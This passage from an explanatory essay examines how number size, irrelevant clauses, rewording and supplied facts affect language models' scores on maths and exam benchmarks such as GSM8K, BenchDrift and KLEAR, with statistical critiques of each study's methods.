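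The problem about Valeria's toys shows how this can matter. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158, got −80, and concluded that the problem contained an error. The reversed subtraction is a mistake in the method, but even without it, the addition error would have led the model to answer 80 instead of 90.

Długosz and colleagues measured the size of the numbers in a question by taking the base-10 logarithm of each one written in digits and adding them up:

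*γ* = Σ log₁₀(*n*)

Each extra digit in a number adds about 1 to *γ*, which is 5.1 for Sophie's problem and 7.4 for Valeria's. Adding *γ* to the mixed model made it possible to estimate the effect of being a variant separately from the effect of larger numbers. For Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, each unit increase in *γ* multiplied the odds of a right answer by 0.77. By that estimate, moving from Sophie's numbers to Valeria's multiplies the odds by about 0.56, apart from any effect of the question being unfamiliar.

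| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio for variants | Odds ratio after allowing for number size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 (not significant) |
| gemma-2b | 19% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 (not significant) |
| gemma-2-9b | 69% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Meta-Llama-3-8B | 55% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 |
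| gemma-7b-it | 31% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 (not significant) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 (not significant) |

For four of the eight models, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant once the analysis allowed for number size. The estimated effect for gemma-2b, one of these four, was still large, with the odds ratio moving only from 0.42 to 0.49. Among these four models, number size accounts for roughly half of the effect for Phi-3.5-mini and less for the other three. It accounts for little or none of the effect for gemma-2-9b, Mathstral and Llama-3-8B.

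Ivanova and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about Phi-3.5-mini by a different method. They gave it plain additions and measured how its accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. From this they estimated that it would get all three sums in the toy problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges, and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include Sophie's numbers. The 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9-point fall that Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported for this model. The gap for Llama3-8b-instruct was only 0.8 points. Both estimates come from a single template, and the other 99 may have had better ranges.

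A number is a surface feature in the sense that changing it doesn't change the principle. But 71 + 47 + 30 needs more digits and more carrying than 31 + 8 + 9, so one toy problem is harder than the other, even though the two are isomorphic by the looser definition that physics education researchers use. A test of only whether a model finds the right steps should use new numbers with the same number of digits and a similar amount of carrying, or keep the original numbers in some variants.

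A wrong sum is evidence that a model can't reliably solve word problems, but not that it can't work out which operations to use. Mirzadeh and colleagues' conclusion was closer to the second claim. Errors in calculation and errors in choosing operations are sometimes hard to separate, though. The pupils pricing cheese, for example, switched from multiplication to division because of the number. Długosz and colleagues cite a study by Shrestha and colleagues in which larger numbers likewise often disrupted models' reasoning and not just their calculations.

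### The same questions in other formats

Długosz and colleagues then gave the eight models the same questions in four other formats. In the original prompt, every worked example began with an instruction to think step by step. The first new format reworded the example solutions in plain language. The second divided them into what is given, what to find and the solution. In the other two, one simple and one structured, the model wrote a short program and a computer ran it.

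For five of the eight models, the difference between originals and variants was not significant in any of the four new formats. If those models had been unable to reason about unfamiliar numbers, a new format should not have helped.

However, the gap can close in different ways. With the structured plain-language format, gemma-2-9b improved on the variants from 61.1% to 71.2%, matching its score on the originals. Phi-3.5-mini's gap also closed in that format, but mainly because its score on the originals fell from 87% to 77%. One possible reason is that the usual GSM8K layout had helped it recall those problems from training. Llama-3-8B got only 16% of the originals and 13.2% of the variants right in the structured format, often because it gave no answer, and scores that low leave little room for a gap.

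Długosz and colleagues proposed a different explanation for several of the models:

- **phi-2 struggled with arithmetic.** Its gap remained in both plain-language formats and disappeared when a computer did the sums. With the simple program format, it got 66.6% of the variants right, compared with 39.7% in the original format, while its score on the originals barely moved.
- **gemma-2b lost track of which number belonged to what.** Its gap remained when the examples were reworded but disappeared when it had to list the quantities first.
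- **Llama-3-8B could not follow a new format and solve the problem at once.** This would explain the empty answers.

The case for phi-2 is the strongest, although not all of its mistakes were in arithmetic. In one problem, Liam hires a car for six hours, with the first hour free. Phi-2 kept doubling the hourly price past the forty-fifth hour. The case for gemma-2b is weaker. Listing the quantities raised its score on the variants only from 10.9% to 14.5%, while its score on the originals fell from 21% to 12%. If the list had helped the model keep track of the numbers, the originals should have become easier too.

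For gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, the gap appeared only in the original format, and number size did not explain it. Długosz and colleagues could find no explanation other than patterns learnt in training. Mirzadeh and colleagues had proposed a similar explanation for all the models, but here it applies only to these two.

Długosz and colleagues inferred these explanations only from the models' answers, and they say that confirming them would require looking at the models' internal workings. A gap that vanishes in every new format might also mean that the model is extremely sensitive to formatting. Their measure of number size ignores fractions, decimals and the difficulty of particular operations. All 20 models were open, had 27 billion parameters or fewer, and were already old in 2026. The sample didn't include OpenAI's models, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems, though the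 scores of GPT-4o and o1-mini had fallen by less than a point in the original study.

### A clause that should make no difference

The largest drops in accuracy in the original study came from a separate test, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that doesn't affect the solution. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, since the smaller ones still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted five and answered 185.

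When the renumbered problems also had an extra clause, scores fell below those on the original GSM8K problems by 17.5 points (o1-preview) to 65.7 points (Phi-3-mini). Ivanova and colleagues had found little evidence of a decline on the renumbered problems alone, but they found these drops significant for every model. Larger numbers can't be the main cause, because GPT-4o scored 94.9% on the renumbered problems and 63.0% once the clause was added.

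The clause resembles a salient distracting feature in a physics question, such as the unneeded coefficients in Singh's question about the parked car or the frictional force in the ramp question. In each case, the question contains an unneeded number and a hint about how to use it. The problem without the clause can also serve as the screening question. GPT-4o could evidently do the arithmetic, so a failure of recognition is a natural explanation for its errors.

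Newton's laws determine whether a coefficient of friction matters for a parked car, but whether five small kiwis matter depends on what the person asking wants to know. A reader may assume that the clause about their size is there for a reason. The ramp question had some of this ambiguity too.

Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the eight worked examples in the prompt with eight solved versions of the same problem, without the extra clause. A model then only had to repeat the steps with new numbers. Phi-3-medium's accuracy hardly improved, from 29.4% to 30.2%. But Gemma2b, one of the weakest models in the study, rose from 4.7% to 48.3%, and Mistral-7b from 16.2% to 62.5%. Copying a pattern was the right strategy here, and two weaker models did this better than a stronger one. This is some evidence against the view that the models failed because they could only match patterns.

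*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeats the test with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues never released their clauses, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, and this produced 945 usable questions. On the full set, scores fell by about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 passed. On those 117 questions, the models scored at most 2 points lower than without the clauses, and none of the differences was significant.

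Some of the rejected clauses were faulty. One stated that three of a player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers". This changes the score, so the answer key was wrong and a model that took the clause into account was right. If the original test contained many clauses like this, part of the drop that Mirzadeh and colleagues reported came from faulty variants.

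But the check may also have removed the best distractions. It kept a clause saying that four of the boys in a problem are siblings of some of the girls, which is unlikely to tempt anyone to subtract four. It rejected "last season the same bags used to contain 8 kgs each", in a problem that also gives the current weight. The rejected clause is much more like the coefficient of friction for a parked car, because it supplies a tempting number that a careful reader can rule out. When Opus 4.6 did the checking instead, it kept 36% of the clauses and the falls were still not significant, so the newer models probably do cope with many irrelevant clauses. But neither check selected for temptation, so these results don't show how the models would do on clauses that are both tempting and clearly irrelevant.

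## Rewording that rescues answers as well as breaking them

The rewritten GSM8K problems had new numbers, so some of the lost accuracy came from harder arithmetic. Rewording a problem without changing its answer avoids this. Thakur, An and colleagues did this in *The Wording Effect* (2026), using BenchDrift, a system built at IBM Research. They tested eight open-weight models, with 7 to 34 billion parameters, on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard, a set of difficult multi-step mathematics problems. Each problem had about 20 rewordings on average.

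Rewording often turned right answers into wrong ones, but it also turned many wrong answers into right ones. Thakur and colleagues see the second kind of change as a sign of a capability that the original wording had hidden. If they are right, rewording could reveal knowledge that a model has but failed to use.

### Four books on a shelf

In one GSM8K problem, the first of four books is 31 mm thick and the second is 50 mm thick. The third is 5 mm thinner than the second, and the fourth is twice as thick as the first. The total is 31 + 50 + 45 + 62 = 188 mm, and Phi-4, a Microsoft model, gets this right. BenchDrift makes four kinds of change:

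- Linguistic changes alter the wording or style. One version politely asks the reader to "be so kind as to calculate" the total. Phi-4 still answers 188 mm.
- Referential changes rename things. The second book becomes the "next" book and the third the "following" book, and Phi-4 is right again.
- Pragmatic changes alter the tone or setting. The shelf becomes an art display in a studio, which makes no difference either.
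- Structural changes reorganise the problem. One version breaks it into a series of smaller questions that ends with the total thickness. Phi-4 replies that there is not enough information.

The paper abridges the last version to a string of questions that don't give any of the thicknesses. If the full version didn't give them either, Phi-4 was right and the variant was faulty.

A validation step is meant to catch such faults. One language model writes the rewordings, and a second checks whether a reader who had never seen the original would reach the same answer. Replacing "30 minutes" with "half an hour" passes this check, but replacing "8 days" with "72 hours" fails because 8 days is 192 hours. A third model marks the answers. The second model's check matters a lot because the listed structural changes include "content removal" and "added ambiguity".

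Thakur and colleagues then sort the problems by what happened to the answer. Positive drift is the share of all problems that a model got wrong in the original wording but right in at least one rewording. Negative drift is the share that it got right in the original but wrong in at least one rewording. These give two further scores:

best case = reported score + positive drift

worst case = reported score − negative drift

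The best case counts a problem as solved if the model solved any version of it, and the worst case only if it solved every version. Phi-4's reported score on GSM8K was 93.4%. Adding its positive drift of 5.8% gives a best case of 99.2%, and subtracting its negative drift of 55.2% gives a worst case of 38.2%. Across all the models and benchmarks, the best and worst cases were 74.7 points apart on average.

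### Do strong models depend more on wording?

On MATH-Hard, Mistral-7B had positive drift of 37.6% and negative drift of 9.0%, roughly the reverse of Phi-4's pattern on GSM8K. Thakur and colleagues conclude that weak models gain more from rewording than they lose, while strong models lose far more than they gain. From this they infer that the best models' scores depend most on the wording.

Much of this pattern follows from how many answers each model originally got right or wrong. Phi-4 got 33 of the 500 GSM8K problems wrong, so it could gain at most 33 correct answers. Mistral-7B could lose at most 45 on MATH-Hard, because it got only 45 right, and it lost all of them. The last two columns of the table give each kind of drift as a share of the answers that could have changed in that direction.

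| Model and benchmark | Reported | Worst case | Best case | Right answers broken | Wrong answers rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, GSM8K | 93.4% | 38.2% | 99.2% | 59% | 88% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 48.4% | 2.8% | 91.2% | 94% | 83% |
| Phi-4, MMLU | 80.6% | 21.4% | 95.6% | 73% | 77% |
| Mistral-7B, MMLU | 54.8% | 14.2% | 92.4% | 74% | 83% |
| Phi-4, MATH-Hard | 58.8% | 15.2% | 83.6% | 74% | 60% |
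| Mistral-7B, MATH-Hard | 9.0% | 0.0% | 46.6% | 100% | 41% |

Mistral-7B, the weaker model, lost a larger share of its right answers after rewording than Phi-4 did on both mathematics benchmarks. On MMLU, the two models lost about the same share.

### What twenty attempts do to a score

Suppose a system is right 95% of the time on each of 20 phrasings of a problem, independently. It will be right on all 20 only 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time. A system that is right just 10% of the time on each phrasing will be right at least once 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% of the time. Neither system's accuracy depends on the phrasing, so a very low worst case and a very high best case can come from answer noise alone.

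Real answers are not independent, because some problems are harder than others in every wording. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, give formulas that allow for this. Let *A* be the share of phrasings of a particular question that a model answers correctly. Over *k* phrasings drawn at random, the chances are

right every time: *Aᵏ*

right at least once: 1 − (1 − *A*)*ᵏ*

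and the evaluator averages each over all the questions. With five phrasings, a model with an 80% chance on every problem is right every time on only 33% of them and at least once on nearly all, while one that always solves the same 80% of the problems scores 80% on both measures.

Meta's Llama-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B show a milder form of this difference on MMLU. Their average scores over all phrasings were almost the same, but Llama-3 was 10.0 points better at getting five out of five right, while Llama-3.1 was 9.3 points better at getting at least one right.

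These comparisons are fair because *k* is the same for both models. In BenchDrift, the number of variants ranges from 3 to 92 per problem and is higher for MMLU than for the mathematics benchmarks. Adding a variant can lower the worst case or raise the best case, but never the reverse, so the gap between them partly depends on how many variants the evaluator wrote. The benchmarks' gaps are therefore not directly comparable.

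Thakur and colleagues measured how much the number of variants matters by drawing smaller random sets of them. With all the variants, 67.2% of problems in this analysis had at least one changed answer. Only 30% of those problems showed up with a single variant, compared with 74% with five and 93% with ten. So one rewording changed the result on about 20% of all the problems analyzed, which is still a lot but much less alarming than a 75-point range.

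The range was also much narrower in the study by Faghih and colleagues, who used a median of seven paraphrases per GSM8K problem. The median model among 21 solved 77.8% of the problems in every wording and 97.8% in at least one. Their paraphrases were also milder than BenchDrift's, with no personas or program-like layouts, so the number of variants is not the only reason for the narrower range.

### What a rescued answer shows

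In an earlier paper, *Same Question, Different Answers*, the same team (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) argued for treating rescues as a sign of knowledge. They reasoned that a model is very unlikely to name the capital of France by luck, even if it knows that the answer is a city, so one right answer among several paraphrases is strong evidence that the model knows the capital.

A correct answer to a reworded question suggests hidden knowledge if the question is open and the alternative explanation is a blind guess. The evidence is weaker if the model has narrowed the answer to two or three candidates, since it may pick a different one each time the wording changes. The inference fails for MMLU, where each question has four options, because someone who guessed at random on each of 20 versions would be right at least once 99.7% of the time. Granite-34B-Code, an IBM model for programming,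 rose from 46.4% to a best case of 89.6%, but this rise need not reflect hidden knowledge.

Rewording a mathematics problem can solve part of it. One BenchDrift problem is to find the total cost of four apples at $3 each and two oranges at $5 each. The program-like version names each price and quantity and gives the total as apple price times apple quantity plus orange price times orange quantity. Choosing those operations is most of what the original problem tests. A model that solves only the program-like version can multiply and add, but may not know what to multiply. Program-like versions rescued 21.6% of wrong answers, one of the highest rates in the study.

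Sometimes a model fails because the original question is poorly worded. *RePro* (2026) rewrites problems from the MATH benchmark and keeps only those whose answers pass a proof-based check. Many models did worse on the rewritten problems, and Qwen2-1.5B fell by 21.1 points on the easiest level. But some models improved, often because the new version stated a condition more clearly or tidied up the notation. In these cases the original wording hid a capability, but a student might have struggled with it too.

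Dividing a question into different tokens can also rescue an answer, even when the wording stays the same. Text can usually be divided in several ways, for example with "probable" as one token or as "prob" and "able". In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) ran OLMo-2 7B at temperature zero on the same prompts divided differently. On both GSM8K and programming problems, the more divisions they tried, the more problems the model solved at least once, including some it had missed with the usual division.

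Those prompts looked identical to a human reader, so the rescues cannot have come from new wording that hinted at the right method. Unusual divisions are rare in training data, so they may disrupt a model more than a light paraphrase does. Still, one success in 20 attempts is weak evidence of recognition failure. The evidence would be stronger if fresh examples of one type of rewording rescued the same problems again, and rescued more of them than an equal number of repeats of the original.

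### Repeating the question

An evaluator can measure the noise by asking the original question as many times as there are rewordings and calculating the best and worst cases in the same way. Only the part of the range that exceeds this baseline can be due to the wording. Thakur and colleagues instead asked each version once at temperature zero, which they say removes sampling noise and so rules out variance between runs.

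Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling, but not the variation from batching on the server, which *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also describes. It also does not remove arbitrary sensitivity, where a meaningless detail of the wording determines which of two nearly equally likely answers the model gives.

In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih and colleagues made the missing comparison between rewording a question and repeating it unchanged. Four models answered about 400 questions from three benchmarks, each in seven wordings, with five attempts per wording at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, answers differed in correctness more often between two wordings than between two attempts at the same wording. For Qwen3-8B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% between wordings and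 6.6% between attempts. In the twelfth, the model got almost everything wrong, so its answers rarely differed in correctness.

Trying five wordings once each, instead of one wording five times, raised the chance of at least one right answer by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of five right answers by 0.5 to 11.3 points. At temperature zero, results differed in up to 4.9% of cases when the same wording was repeated and in up to 16.4% when the wording changed. So wording has an effect beyond run-to-run noise, but it is far smaller than one would infer from BenchDrift's ranges.

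### Comparing with a harmless edit

Repeating a question verbatim cannot show whether a change in wording affects the answer because of its meaning or because the model is sensitive to any edit. Testing that requires harmless edits for comparison. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions and found that the model DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer 14.9% of the time. When they only paraphrased one sentence, the answer changed 14.1% of the time, so the 14.9% rate is weak evidence of gender bias.

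They then re-examined an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and to the style of the text. They compared each change with a paraphrase that altered a similar share of the tokens, since bigger edits tend to change more answers. Only 5 of 120 comparisons were significant, about as many as chance would produce at the 5% level. The same method did detect gender bias when models inferred people's occupations from their biographies, so it can find real effects.

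BenchDrift includes an edit that should be harmless, adding whitespace, although Thakur and colleagues do not use it as a baseline. This edit broke 11.7% of right answers. Dividing the problem into smaller questions, the change that made Phi-4 fail the bookshelf problem, broke 48.9%. The 37-point difference is a better estimate of the harm from dividing the problem than 48.9% is. It may still be too high, because adding whitespace is a much smaller edit, and a paraphrase that changed as much text as the division did might have broken more than 11.7%.

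The rewordings that did the most harm were also largely the same across models. For each model, Thakur and colleagues ranked 32 types of change by the share of right answers each one broke. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Pure noise would not produce this correlation, which is the study's best evidence that some of the drift is systematic. Thakur and colleagues conclude that the fragility comes from the rewording rather than the model.

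However, faulty variants would produce the same agreement between the models. All eight answered the same rewordings, so a type of change that often dropped a necessary fact would cause every model to miss questions it had answered correctly before. Somebody has to read the variants to rule this out.

### Checking the variants and the marking

Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that no human checked BenchDrift's variants or marking, and they call this the most important open question about their exact numbers. They did try different models for writing the variants, checking them and marking the answers. Average negative drift fell from 45.9% to 36.2% when Mistral-Large took over the checking and marking, and it was 34.0% when Qwen3-30B did all three jobs.

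These shifts, of 9.7 and 11.9 points, are larger than the confidence intervals of the individual scores, which extend at most 4.4 points either way. Thakur and colleagues nevertheless consider the shifts small because they believe they lie within those intervals. About a fifth of the negative drift disappeared just because another model did the checking and marking. The ranking of models from most to least fragile hardly changed, so comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the size of the drift.

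In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih and colleagues report that human judges agreed with the automatic check on about 97% to 98% of 1,072 pairs of questions. Even that accuracy is barely enough for a worst-case score. If 2% of variants are faulty, independently of one another, 33% of problems with 20 variants have at least one faulty variant, so a model that never made a mistake could have a worst-case score of only 67%.

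Marking errors do the same damage. Qwen3-8B scored 48.0% on the original GSM8K problems in the BenchDrift study but 93.2% in *Same Question, Different Answers*, while Llama-3.1-8B scored about the same in both (82.6% and 84.9%). The studies' different samples of GSM8K cannot explain a gap of 45 points for one model and 2 for the other. Qwen3-8B also supposedly failed the version of the fruit problem that spelled out the formula. A problem with its output, such as answers being cut off, is more likely than an inability to calculate 4 × 3 + 2 × 5.

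Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found a fault of this kind in their own tests of small models. One prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, but the marking program looked for the answer letter only at the start of the response or of its last line. Accuracy on a set of science questions appeared to fall from 71–90% to 10–20%. When they changed only the marking program, most of the lost accuracy returned.

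### Changes that look like contamination

Some researchers use rewording to detect contamination. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares models' answers to original and paraphrased questions. It assumes that a model with the skill does equally well on both, while a model that memorised the published question does better on the original.

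In *Same Question, Different Answers*, which covers 13 models and four benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues object that models also often fail the original question but solve a paraphrase. Memorising the original cannot explain these cases, and whatever does explain them may also account for some of the losses when questions are reworded that researchers attribute to contamination.

The objection is strongest for individual questions and for tests that start from the questions a model got right. In the team's later study, the median model failed at least one paraphrase of 18% of the GSM8K problems it had solved in the original wording, but it solved at least one paraphrase of 64% of the problems it had originally failed. An evaluator who looked only at the problems it had originally solved might suspect memorisation.

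The objection is weaker for the average score on a whole benchmark, because gains and losses from rewording tend to cancel out. On TruthfulQA, the average over all wordings was higher than the original score for five of the 13 models and lower for eight. On GSM8K, it was lower for all 13, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. We would expect a one-sided fall like this from contamination, but not from arbitrary sensitivity to wording.

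Faulty paraphrases can also make accuracy fall when questions are reworded, since they turn right answers into wrong ones far more often than the reverse. In the July study, human judges disagreed with the automatic check on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs. With a stricter check in October, they disagreed on 2.3%, and the average fall for the six Qwen3 models without reasoning shrank from 5.4 points to 2.1. The two studies used slightly different sets of problems, but the comparison suggests that more than half of the apparent contamination came from bad paraphrases. The remaining 2.1 points could be contamination, or the benchmark's wording may be clearer than the paraphrases.

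Sometimes rewording fixes about as many answers as it breaks. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked four models, three of which can process images, multiple-choice questions about slides of diseased tissue. Paraphrasing the questions did not measurably change any model's accuracy, but it changed 8% to 23% of the answers, so a doctor who reworded a question about a slide could get a different diagnosis. About as many answers must have gone from right to wrong as from wrong to right, while others went from one wrong option to another. Arbitrary sensitivity to wording would produce this balance, but contamination or harder wording alone would not.

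SlideChat, the most stable of the four under paraphrase, barely used the slides. In a separate test, it answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it. The language model it was built on answered only 43.5% correctly without the slide. Zhang and colleagues conclude that SlideChat had learned regularities in its training questions that let it answer without using the image.

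## Tests that hold the knowledge fixed, and tests that hold the reasoning fixed

Physics education researchers use screening questions to separate missing knowledge from recognition failure. The closest counterpart for language models is *KLEAR*, a set of 287 Korean multiple-choice questions. For *KLEAR*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) rewrote exam questions so that the facts stayed the same but became harder to connect to the case described. IsoSci, another 2026 benchmark, instead keeps the solution steps and changes the facts.

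### One rule and three kinds of case

Kim and colleagues began with 7,340 questions from three Korean benchmarks. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, sorted them by how much work it takes to connect the needed knowledge to the case. In 61% of them there was no case, because the recalled fact was itself the answer, such as the number of justices on Korea's Constitutional Court. The rest fell into three levels, which Kim and colleagues illustrate with the rule that an employer must give a worker 30 days' notice of dismissal:

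- **Stated match.** An employer dismisses a worker at once, without any notice. The question states outright the fact that the rule depends on.
- **Inferred match.** The employer tells the worker not to come in from a month from now. The solver has to judge whether this meets the 30-day condition.
- **Competing rules.** The worker has committed serious misconduct, which can justify immediate dismissal. The solver has to decide whether the notice rule or the exception applies.

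One question in KLEAR is about how fire investigators recover traces of an accelerant, a liquid such as petrol that makes a fire spread.

| Level | What happens in the question |
|---|---|
| Stated match | Charcoal hangs in the space above fire debris in a container. |
| Inferred match | An analyst hangs a metal mesh of small black carbon granules inside the lid of a warm, sealed jar, then takes out only the mesh and finds accelerant on it. |
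| Competing rules | A sealed container of debris stands in a hot water bath. A piece of activated carbon hangs above the debris, and water droplets form inside the lid. The analyst puts the carbon in a vial of solvent and injects the liquid into an instrument. |

The answer is always adsorption, in which vapour sticks to the surface of the carbon. With competing rules, each wrong option also has some support. The droplets suggest steam distillation, the vial suggests solvent extraction, and the position of the carbon suggests the headspace method, which directly analyses the gas above the debris.

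A.X K1, a Korean model, chose the headspace method on the grounds that the vapour was collected above the sample, although its output also mentioned that the carbon had adsorbed the vapour. Forensic chemists commonly call this procedure "passive headspace concentration with activated charcoal", so the answer has some merit, and the question may test the exam's terminology as much as the chemistry.

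To keep the knowledge fixed, GPT-5.5 first listed the facts behind each source question, including those behind the wrong options, and noted how the facts interact and what to leave out. It then wrote the new questions from this list. When Kim and colleagues withheld the list and only told the model to rely on the same knowledge, 20.4% of the new questions needed outside facts, compared with 1.9% with the list.

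GPT-5.5 also audited the questions, and Kim and colleagues dropped any that a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, could answer. Of 1,964 candidates, 623 passed these checks. Human annotators examined 301 of them and accepted 287, including 35 that needed revision.

### Classing an error

GPT-5.4 classified the wrong answers into 13 types of failure, using the tested model's written reasoning and a reference solution. In a knowledge failure, the model recalls a fact incorrectly, links it to the wrong thing or leaves out knowledge the question needs. In an application failure, the model includes the relevant knowledge in its reasoning but misapplies it, usually by misjudging when a rule holds. The remaining errors come from invalid outputs and defective questions.

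These categories differ from missing knowledge and recognition failure. If a model has learned a rule but never recalls it, the error is clearly a recognition failure, but GPT-5.4 would class it as a knowledge failure. In 395 of the 3,422 knowledge failures on the original benchmarks, the model never used the specific knowledge required, though it may have had that knowledge in some of these cases.

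Application failures are ambiguous too. If a student used *f* = *μN* for a parked car, GPT-5.4 would presumably classify this error as an application failure, whether the student had forgotten that the formula gives only an upper limit or had never learned that.

### Why knowledge failures fell

Kim and colleagues compared the errors that three Korean models, K-EXAONE, A.X K1 and Solar Open, made on 30 questions at the stated level and on new versions of those questions at both higher levels. Application failures rose from 37.3% of errors with a stated match to 60.0% with an inferred match and 76.9% with competing rules. Knowledge failures fell from 41.8% of errors at the lowest level to 14.3% at the highest. Kim and colleagues conclude that when the knowledge is held fixed, errors shift from knowledge to application as questions require more application.

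The percentages imply that the models gave 67 wrong answers out of 90 at the lowest level and 91 out of 129 at the highest. Application failures therefore rose from 28% to 54% of all answers, so a change in the number of errors doesn't fully explain the trend. But knowledge failures fell from 31% to 10% of all answers. This is odd if the questions need the same knowledge, because a model that lacks a fact when the match is stated should still lack it when the match is harder to see.

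Part of the explanation may be how Kim and colleagues chose the source questions. Almost all were questions that at least two of the three Korean models had missed. Some of those misses were probably bad luck, which would not carry over to new questions. This selection also reverses the screening method, in which Kellar and Heron inferred recognition failure only for students who had passed the easier question. These models had mostly failed it.

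The new questions also make application failures easier to find. GPT-5.5 had to base every wrong option on either applying a competing rule or misjudging the condition of the right rule, so a model that doesn't know the fact and guesses wrong will seem to have misapplied a rule. Longer descriptions of the case may also remind models of facts they would not otherwise have recalled.

The difference between original and new questions is larger than the difference between levels. For each level, the table shows what share of the three models' errors on all questions were application failures.

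| | Original exam questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred match | 41.9% | 67.2% |
| Competing rules | 44.0% | 73.4% |

The original and new questions cover different knowledge, so this comparison is rough. But in the matched set, the lowest level uses original questions and the other two levels use new ones, so the rise from 37.3% to 60.0% combines a change of level with a change in how the questions were written. The rise from 60.0% to 76.9% avoids this problem, though it is based on only 30 sets of questions.

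### Are competing rules simply harder?

On the matched questions, none of the eight models that Kim and colleagues tested did better with competing rules than with an inferred match. A.X K1's score fell from 51.7% with an inferred match to 21.7% with competing rules, the only statistically significant drop. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3% on both.

Even a clear drop would not show that models have particular trouble choosing between rules, because the questions with competing rules are also longer (an average of 349 characters, compared with 198 for inferred-match questions) and GPT-5.5 was instructed to make them harder. A fairer comparison would add irrelevant details to the inferred-match questions to make them equally long.

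Screening with GPT-5-nano may have made the difference between levels look smaller than it is. GPT-5-nano missed 26% of the candidates with an inferred match, compared with 36% to 46% of those with competing rules. Dropping the questions it got right removed a larger share of the easier level, so the remaining inferred-match questions were probably unusually hard.

### Supplying the facts

Putting the knowledge in the prompt is another way to test whether a model lacks it. If the model then succeeds, missing knowledge seems to have caused the earlier failure. If it still fails, something else must be wrong. Kim and colleagues gave the models three facts from the list for each source question. In a further test, they added statements about how the facts apply. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on all 287 questions.

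| Model | Inferred match | With facts | Competing rules | With facts | With facts and how to apply them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-EXAONE | 50.0 | 92.3 | 45.5 | 75.6 | 87.1 |
| A.X K1 | 56.4 | 84.6 | 37.3 | 64.6 | 79.9 |
| Solar Open | 41.0 | 83.3 | 28.2 | 62.7 | 77.0 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 25.6 | 47.4 | 23.4 | 36.8 | 50.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 64.1 | 91.0 | 60.3 | 81.3 | 87.6 |
| Qwen3.5 | 76.9 | 94.9 | 68.9 | 80.9 | 87.6 |
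| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.3 | 98.7 | 81.8 | 89.5 | 94.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91.0 | 100.0 | 92.3 | 94.3 | 97.1 |

When given the facts, every model except Aya Expanse scored between 83.3% and 100% on the inferred-match questions, but between 62.7% and 94.3% on the questions with competing rules. Adding the statements about application raised scores on the competing-rule questions by another 2.9 to 15.3 points. Aya Expanse was the only model without a reasoning mode, and about 16% of its responses contained no answer.

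Supplying the facts reduced errors by more than GPT-5.4's classification of them would suggest. With competing rules, GPT-5.4 attributed 19.5% of the Korean models' errors to knowledge, but supplying the facts cut their errors by 49%, from 395 to 203. With an inferred match, it attributed 25.2% to knowledge, but the facts cut the errors by 74%, from 119 to 31. If the facts helped only by filling gaps in the models' knowledge, they should not have fixed so many errors classed as application failures.

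The most likely reason is that supplied knowledge also acts as a hint. The lists contain between 4 and 17 facts, so a prompt with three of them shows which ones probably matter. A model that had learned the rule but failed to use it would then also succeed. In an earlier test on the original questions, Kim and colleagues gave two of the Korean models the correct knowledge. This fixed 85% to 91% of the errors that GPT-5.4 had classified as faulty recall, but also 76% to 79% of those it had classified as misjudging when a rule holds. A correct answer after the facts are supplied is therefore weak evidence that the model lacked them.

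An evaluator could reduce the hint by mixing the relevant facts with irrelevant ones, or by first asking the model to state the rule in a separate prompt. If the model states the rule unaided but still misses the question, missing knowledge is probably not the cause. Kim and colleagues tried neither approach, and they did not test whether irrelevant text of the same length would change the scores.

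A wrong answer after the facts are supplied is more informative. When the prompt defined all four recovery methods, A.X K1 switched its answer from the headspace method to solvent extraction, which is also wrong. It chose the correct answer, adsorption, only after the prompt added that the recovery principle matters more than the location, and that capturing vapour on charcoal counts as adsorption. By then the prompt contained most of the reasoning needed to apply the definitions, so the model had little left to work out.

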